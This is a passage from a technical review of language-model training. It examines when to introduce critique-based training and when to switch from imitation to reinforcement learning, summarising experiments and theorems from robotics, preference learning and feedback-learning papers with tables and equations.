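- Training on a randomly chosen revision added 0.6.
- Choosing better revisions added 0.7.
- Giving more weight to unlikely but successful tokens added 3.1.

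The revisions seem to contribute little until the last change is made, but the changes depend on one another. LUFFY also learned little from demonstrations until its developers gave more weight to unfamiliar steps. Revisions prompted by a critique are difficult to learn from for the same reason, since their most useful tokens are often ones the model would rarely write unaided.

### Does the timing matter?

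Researchers have used critique after very different amounts of earlier training:

| Method | Training before critique | Training after critique |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Pretraining | AI comparisons and reinforcement learning |
| Critique Fine-Tuning | Usually pretraining only | Usually none |
| Zeng and colleagues' agents | A released model's full training | None, or RLVR |
| DeepSeek-V4's rubric rewards | SFT | On-policy distillation |
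| Song and colleagues' text feedback | SFT and preference training | None |

So critique doesn't have to come last. It is harder to establish whether it works better early or late in training, because few of these experiments compare the two.

Wang, Yue and Chen came close. They combined their critiques with 50,000 demonstrations from a separate high-quality mathematics dataset and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in four ways:

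| Training | Average on six mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| Critiques only | 57.1 |
| Critiques and demonstrations mixed | 54.8 |
| Two stages, apparently critiques first | 51.6 |
| Demonstrations only | 49.7 |

Adding a separate imitation stage removed most of the advantage of critique training. This looks like the forgetting that occurs when SFT follows another kind of training, and mixing the imitation and critique data reduced it. But no run in the experiment clearly puts imitation first, which is the order most developers would use. The demonstrations also came from a different source and may simply have been less useful to this model.

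Zeng and colleagues tested whether critique training prepares a model well for reinforcement learning. They ran 300 steps of GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model, starting from the original model, from a version that had imitated the expert's successful attempts, and from a version that had learned from critiques and corrections. The critique-trained version finished about 5 points ahead of the other two on new customer service tasks and matched the original model's best result after about 60 steps. The version that had imitated the expert earned high rewards on the training tasks but did no better than the original on new ones, perhaps because it had learned patterns specific to the training tasks.

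This is good evidence that a critique stage can replace an imitation stage before RLVR, at least for one small model. It doesn't show that critique works better before reinforcement learning than during or after it. *Critique-GRPO* reports a statistically significant improvement over a baseline that handles the steps in sequence. That favours using critique during reinforcement learning, but merging the steps can change other things besides their timing.

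None of these experiments changes only when critique enters training while keeping the model, the critiques and the computation the same. Such an experiment would be difficult to design because a critique describes the mistakes in a particular answer, and the model makes different mistakes after a round of SFT or preference training. Reusing the old critiques would give the later stage outdated feedback, while collecting new ones would change the data as well as the timing. Researchers could run both versions, with the same critic and number of critiques, to measure how much each effect matters.

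Until someone does this, the strongest argument for using critique early is that when a model fails often, rewards carry little information, whereas a critique can explain each failure and is less likely to be a false alarm. The argument for waiting is that a model needs some competence to benefit from its own second attempts, as the results with small models show. A developer with a strong outside critic can therefore start earlier than one who relies on the model to teach itself.

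Critique that helps people judge difficult answers becomes more useful as answers get harder to check. A developer may need critique both early, to teach a weak model what it is getting wrong, and later, to help people compare a strong model's answers.

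## Does any theory predict when to switch?

Several theories explain why imitation tends to come first and when reinforcement learning should be worthwhile, but none predicts when a developer should switch methods for a language model. The clearest theorem about the order of training methods comes from robotics.

### Demonstrations before questions

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, studied a robot that has to work out what a person wants. The person can demonstrate a task, for instance by steering the robot's arm, or can say which of two trajectories (complete movements) is better. The reward for a trajectory $\xi$ is linear:

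$$R(\xi) = \omega\cdot\Phi(\xi)$$

Here $\Phi(\xi)$ lists known features, such as the arm's height and its distance from an obstacle, and $\omega$ holds the unknown weights the person puts on them. The person is noisily rational, meaning they favor better trajectories but sometimes make mistakes. The probability of a demonstration is proportional to $e^{\beta R(\xi)}$, and choices between two trajectories follow the Bradley-Terry model.

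The robot keeps a probability distribution over $\omega$ and updates it by Bayes' rule after each demonstration or answer. It then chooses the question $Q$ whose answer $q$ should reveal most about $\omega$:

$$I(\omega;q \mid Q) = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H(q \mid \omega, Q)\big]$$

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the person's own uncertainty when choosing. A good question is therefore one that the person finds easy to answer but whose answer the robot can't predict.

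Bıyık and colleagues proved that a robot that sees demonstrations before asking questions gains at least as much information as one that asks first. Their proof splits the total information into what the demonstrations provide and what the answers add. A robot that has seen the demonstrations can choose questions about whatever is still unclear. It can also ask the same questions it would have asked without them, so seeing them first can't leave it with less information.

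Suppose, for example, that the person's preferred setting is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, so identifying it takes 2 bits. A demonstration shows only whether the setting is in the lower or upper half, and the robot may ask one question of the form "Is it more than $t$?"

- **Demonstration first:** The demonstration gives 1 bit. If the setting is in the lower half, the robot asks whether it is more than 1, and if it is in the upper half, whether it is more than 3. Either answer identifies the setting, for a total of 2 bits.
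- **Question first:** The most informative single question is whether the setting is more than 2, but the demonstration then repeats the answer, and the total is 1 bit. A robot that plans ahead asks whether it is more than 1. The demonstration then leaves it knowing that the setting is 1, that it is 2, or that it is 3 or 4. These outcomes have probabilities of ¼, ¼ and ½, so the total is $\tfrac14\cdot 2+\tfrac14\cdot 2+\tfrac12\cdot 1 = 1.5$ bits, the most this order can give.

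The proof holds for a single question. When the robot asks several questions, it picks each one as if it were the last, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that this greedy method isn't guaranteed to find the best series. A greedy series chosen after the demonstrations could in principle do worse than one chosen before them.

#### When to stop asking

Bıyık and colleagues also give a stopping rule. Each question has a cost $c(Q)$, such as the person's time, on the same scale as the information. The robot stops when even the best available question costs more than it is worth:

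$$\max_Q\big[\,I(\omega;q \mid Q) - c(Q)\,\big] < 0$$

Their proof relies on answers overlapping, so that a question asked later adds no more on average than it would now. That is true of a list of questions fixed in advance, but it can fail when each question depends on the previous answer. Suppose a value is 0 with 99 percent probability and otherwise equally likely to be any of 1,024 other numbers, and each question carries a penalty of a tenth of a bit. The best first question, whether the value is 0, yields only 0.08 bits on average, so under the rule you would stop. But in the rare case where the answer is no, ten more questions would yield a full bit each. Asking the first question, and the other ten when the answer is no, would yield 0.18 bits on average for an average penalty of 0.11.

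In four simulated tasks, the rule nevertheless stopped the questioning at close to the best point.

#### How much the order matters in practice

To compare orders, Bıyık and colleagues simulated people with randomly chosen preferences on the same four tasks, including driving and throwing an object into a basket. The robot received one demonstration and asked 15 questions, and the researchers repeated each set-up 100 times. Putting the demonstration first consistently brought the robot's estimate closer to the true weights, but the differences were small. Leaving out the demonstration did much more harm, especially after only a few questions.

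Even these small differences may be larger than usual. The researchers used only one demonstration because adding more made the orders almost indistinguishable. That demonstration was the best of a large set of trajectories and contained no human error.

An earlier account of the method, *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019), explains why the two kinds of feedback work well together. A demonstration quickly finds the rough region of the right weights, and comparisons, which are slow to find that region on their own, then locate the weights precisely. In one of the later simulations, a robot with one demonstration learned as much about driving from 10 questions as a robot without one learned from 30.

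#### Why the theorem doesn't carry over

The theorem depends on the robot choosing its questions. If a developer already has a fixed set of demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$ and a fixed set of comparisons $q$, Bayes' rule gives the same result in either order:

$$P(\omega \mid \mathcal{D}, q) \;\propto\; P(\omega)\,P(\mathcal{D} \mid \omega)\,P(q \mid Q,\omega)$$

The theorem therefore gives no reason to run SFT before DPO on stored pairs. Its closest match in language model training is InstructGPT's procedure, where training the SFT model on demonstrations influenced which answers labelers compared.

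A language model also doesn't learn by Bayes' rule. The robot's belief keeps everything it has learned, whereas language models are prone to the forgetting that Fernando and colleagues analysed. The robot has no cold start because it can plan and display any trajectory, but a language model can provide only the answers it already writes for comparison.

Finally, the theorem puts the demonstrations first but doesn't specify how many to collect, and Bıyık and colleagues leave that question open. In a simulated reaching task, three demonstrations worked less well than one, because poor examples made the robot confident about the wrong weights. Bıyık and colleagues also leave open how to order several kinds of feedback that the robot can request, as a developer might request comparisons and critiques.

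### A random switch point

Cheng, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Policy Learning through Imitation and Reinforcement*, proved a result about the switch itself. Their method, LOKI, has a learner imitate an expert for $K$ updates and then improve by reinforcement learning. The expert can be mediocre, but it has to supply an action for any state the learner reaches. LOKI picks $K$ at random from a range, with later switch points more likely:

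$$P(K=n) = \frac{n^d}{\sum_{m=N_{\min}}^{N_{\max}} m^d}$$

With a range of 10 to 20 updates and $d=3$, the learner has a 19 percent chance of switching after update 20 and a 2 percent chance after update 10.

The randomness is there because of what imitation theory can guarantee. As the learner imitates, its policy improves on average but not at every update, so any particular switch point might land on a bad one. A random switch point turns the guarantee about the average into a guarantee about the expected policy at the switch. If $J$ is the cost a policy incurs and $\pi_{\text{expert}}$ is the expert's policy, then

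$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi_K)\big] \le J(\pi_{\text{expert}}) + \Delta$$

The gap $\Delta$ is small when the learner can represent the expert's behaviour and has had enough updates to learn it. Reinforcement learning then proceeds almost as if it had started from the expert. LOKI beats reinforcement learning from scratch if using those first $K$ updates for reinforcement learning would leave the learner worse than $J(\pi_{\text{expert}})+\Delta$.

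Cheng and colleagues tested LOKI on five simulated control tasks, using partly trained policies as experts. In a task with a walking robot, pure imitation took about 15 updates to match an expert that had needed 100 updates of reinforcement learning, then stopped improving. LOKI learned as quickly at first, passed the expert after the switch and ended up performing as well as runs that had started from the expert's weights. The main comparisons didn't include a fixed switch point, so they don't show whether choosing the switch point at random helped.

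The proof requires the imitation loss to be strongly convex, roughly a bowl with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss generally isn't, although LOKI worked with small networks in the experiments. The proof also needs an expert that responds to the learner's own states. On-policy distillation provides one, but SFT on stored answers doesn't, so LOKI supports distillation followed by RLVR better than it supports SFT followed by RLVR. Acikgoz and colleagues also got better results with distillation first. In either case, the developer must choose the range for $K$ in advance, and the method doesn't adjust it to the learner's progress.

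### When checking is easier than producing

LOKI's reinforcement learning stage helps because the learner can observe its real rewards and the expert is imperfect. The benefit is harder to explain when the reward comes from a model trained on human comparisons, because neither training that model nor sampling new answers adds human judgements to the data. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO and reinforcement learning against a reward model reach the same policy if training finds the exact optimum and the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions.

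Their experiments gave a different result. They trained Pythia models to summarise posts, starting every method from the same SFT checkpoint. For ordinary DPO, they used the stored human comparisons. For the online version, they used a reward model trained on the same comparisons to rank 25 new summaries of each post, then ran DPO on the best and worst. The online version won by about 10 to 12 percentage points in GPT-4o's judgements, and the gap stayed roughly constant as they varied the amount of human data.

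Swamy and colleagues found several explanations insufficient. For example, online training on nearly three times as many prompts hardly improved the results. They favour a generation-verification gap, meaning that on many tasks a rule for recognising a good answer is simpler than a procedure for producing one. In their maze example, a few successful routes are enough to learn that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy has to know which way to turn in every cell.

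Networks tend to need less data to learn simple functions, so the reward model can find the simple rule first. Reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that are optimal for some simple rule, while DPO searches all policies. A second theorem shows that, under certain conditions, the two-stage procedure gives the same result as fitting a policy from that smaller set directly to the comparisons.

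This explanation predicts that the advantage should disappear when checking is no simpler than producing, and Swamy and colleagues tested that in two ways:

- **Two-word summaries:** With so little to write, producing an answer is about as simple as judging one. Online training improved the win rate by only about 1 percentage point.
- **Matching a reference:** They replaced the human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for how many words of a human-written summary appear in the model's summary in the same order. A perfect checker would have to know the human summary, and a model that knew it could simply copy it. Online training brought no improvement.

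They also found that a reward model much smaller than the summarising model picked good summaries nearly as well as one of the same size. This is evidence that checking summaries was simpler than writing them, but it is indirect because nobody measured the complexity of either task.

All these runs followed SFT and used comparisons, so they test a move from stored comparisons to online ones. Swamy and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to demonstrations and to automatic checks. If so, moving from imitation to reinforcement learning helps most when good answers are easy to recognise but hard to write, and demonstrations of them are scarce. Checking the date in the bridge summary fits that description. Copying a publisher's house style from sample articles may not, because a checker would have to learn much the same style as the writer. The theory predicts no advantage from switching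 when data is unlimited.

However, the gap between checking and producing is a property of the task, so it is little help in predicting when to switch during training. The proofs assume that training finds the best policy, which removes the cold-start problem that makes early imitation useful.

### How much data each stage needs

Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (*Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects*, 2026) include pretraining in their theory, so they can study when a model is ready for each kind of later training. They analyse a very simple transformer that sees examples of a linear relationship and has to estimate the relationship's hidden weights in several steps. Pretraining covers some directions in the data well and others poorly, and the final test gives more weight to the poorly covered ones.

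In this model, SFT supplies a target for every step. The model represents reinforcement learning as "outcome supervision", which compares only the final estimate with the truth. It leaves out sampling, advantages and most of the other parts of an algorithm such as GRPO.

A version with a single direction shows why the starting point matters. Let $\sigma_0$ measure how well pretraining covered the direction and $\delta$ how much the new task adds. Each reasoning step multiplies the remaining error by about $-\delta/\sigma_0$, so after $k$ steps the size of the error is

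$$\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma_0}\right)^{k}$$

times what it was at the start. With eight steps and a ratio of 0.5, the error shrinks to 0.4 percent of its original size. With a ratio of 2, it grows 256-fold, and training on the outcome becomes unstable unless the updates are tiny. SFT avoids this compounding because it corrects each step separately. The theory therefore recommends outcome training for skills that the model has partly learned and SFT for those it mostly lacks.

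It also predicts that too much SFT data can do harm. SFT works best on examples the pretrained model finds hard, but real datasets also involve skills it already has, and fitting those examples can damage them. In simulations with such interference, the error fell as the number of examples grew, then rose again. When the interference was strong, even a very large dataset did worse than the best small one. A GPT-2-style network with 9.5 million parameters also improved and then got worse as SFT data increased, while its results under outcome supervision improved with more data.

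Ding and colleagues got their highest ceilings from 889,000 demonstrations, but they measured those ceilings only in mathematics. Interference would show up mainly in other skills, as it may have when Bansal and colleagues ran SFT on mathematics, so the result may not contradict the advice to keep SFT datasets small.

The main limitation for timing is that Javanmard and colleagues start both SFT and outcome supervision from the pretrained model and never run one after the other. Their ratio suggests what SFT would have to achieve before outcome training could work, but they don't calculate when SFT achieves it.

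### Predicting results from what a model can already do

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes taking two measurements before reinforcement learning begins. One is full-solution support, which is pass@k with a large $k$. The other is primitive coverage, which is the success rate on the weakest step of a solution when each step is tested separately.

When a model knows the steps and often combines them correctly, reinforcement learning should make the solutions it already finds more frequent. When it knows the steps but almost never combines them correctly, it may need demonstrations of complete solutions. When it lacks some of the steps, it should learn those first.

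Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Qu used SFT to train three small models on different mixtures of single operations and combined problems, then gave all three the same GRPO training on combined problems. Each cell below shows pass@64 on the test problems before GRPO, followed by pass@1 after it.

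| SFT before GRPO | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combined examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 3% → 17% | 2% → 23% | 9% → 40% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 18% → 45% | 63% → 98% | 7% → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 89% → 99% | 99% → 99% | 53% → 87% |

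Models that had learned both F and G performed each one almost perfectly, yet two of the three learned nothing from GRPO because they never completed the combined task and so received no reward. Training on at most a few hundred combined examples first was enough for GRPO to work. This qualifies the result in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, where SFT on separate skills prepared a model well for combining them.

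Gemma is the exception, since it improved after failing all 150 test problems. Qu examined the training logs and found that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes were enough to start learning. A developer who uses this measurement should therefore take it on the prompts that reinforcement learning will use, with a similar number of attempts.

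Primitive coverage was less useful. Models that saw G only inside combined examples used it correctly in some complete solutions but scored close to zero when tested on G alone. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show primitive coverage improving predictions beyond full-solution support, and offers no principled threshold for either. The framework can indicate that a model isn't ready for reinforcement learning, but not when further SFT stops being worthwhile.

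### A theorem that covers critique

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) provides a theory of learning from written feedback. An agent tries an action and receives text about it, but never sees the reward. It keeps a set of hypotheses about the task and discards those that conflict with the feedback. The paper measures difficulty by the transfer eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest series of actions in which each action's reward is still uncertain after feedback on the earlier ones.

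They apply it to a problem in which the agent must find a sequence of $L$ correct reasoning steps, with $S$ options for each. The last column gives the resulting figure, ignoring constant factors, for five steps with ten options each.

| Feedback on an attempt | Difficulty grows as | Five steps, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | $S^L$ | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first mistake | $S \times L$ | 50 |
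| The correction for the first mistake | $L$ | 5 |
| The full correct solution | Constant | 1 |

With a plain reward, the agent may have to try every combination. If a critique points to the first mistake, the agent can work out one step at a time, with at most ten tries for each. If the critique also supplies the correction, the agent learns a step from each attempt. *Critique-GRPO* uses the same framework to argue that learning from critiques is no harder than learning from rewards, as long as the critiques contain the information the reward would have given.

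The guarantees depend on three assumptions. The agent must be able to work out any action's reward from the true hypothesis, it must be able to tell whether a hypothesis fits the feedback, and the feedback must be unbiased. Unbiased feedback can contain random errors, but on average it must fit the true hypothesis at least as well as any other. A small model that can't act on a critique violates the second assumption, and a critic that consistently prefers its own style may violate the third.

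The theory doesn't determine when critique should enter training. It concerns an agent that learns from feedback in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. It also ranks a full demonstration above every kind of critique, because it counts how much the agent learns from each piece of feedback but not what that feedback costs. A cheap critique could easily teach the agent more per dollar than an expensive demonstration.

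### Comparing the next unit of each signal

Economics suggests a general rule for including costs: switch when the next dollar buys more from the next signal than from the current one. Let $V(s,r)$ be the model's final score after a developer spends $s$ dollars on imitation and $r$ dollars on reinforcement learning. The developer should switch when

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial s} < \frac{\partial V}{\partial r}$$

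The same rule could determine when to move from comparison to critique. Bıyık and colleagues use a simpler version to decide when to stop asking questions, weighing the value of the next question against the effort of asking it.

The difficulty is that $V$ is the score at the end of all training, while a developer in the middle of SFT can see only the current score. One more dollar of imitation changes the current score and also changes how much reinforcement learning will add later. Qu's results show how far apart the visible and final effects can be:

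| Extra imitation | Change in score before GRPO | Change in score after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, after F only: 300 combined examples instead of none | +0.5 points | +39.9 points |
| Gemma-3-1B, after F and G: 300 combined examples instead of 100 | +41.2 points | +1.0 point |

SFT seemed to do almost nothing for Qwen, but it made reinforcement learning possible. It seemed to help Gemma a great deal, though reinforcement learning would have produced nearly all of that improvement anyway. A developer who watched only the current score would stop SFT too early with Qwen and too late with Gemma.

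Even a developer who knew the true final scores could choose wrongly by looking only one step ahead. For all three of Qu's models, adding the first 100 combined examples after F alone didn't raise scores, either before or after GRPO, but 300 examples made it possible for GRPO to improve the model. The marginal rule is reliable when each additional dollar brings less improvement than the one before. This may not hold in a cold start, where the first dollars may bring no improvement until the model begins to succeed, just as the first question about the 1,024 numbers seems not worth asking.

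The direct way to estimate $V$ is to run reinforcement learning from several SFT checkpoints, which uses much of the computation that a well-timed switch would save. Trying the options on a small model first takes less computation, but the result may not hold for a larger one. Qu's three models were all small and went through the same stages, yet after SFT on F and G alone, GRPO took Gemma to 48 percent and left both Qwen models at zero.
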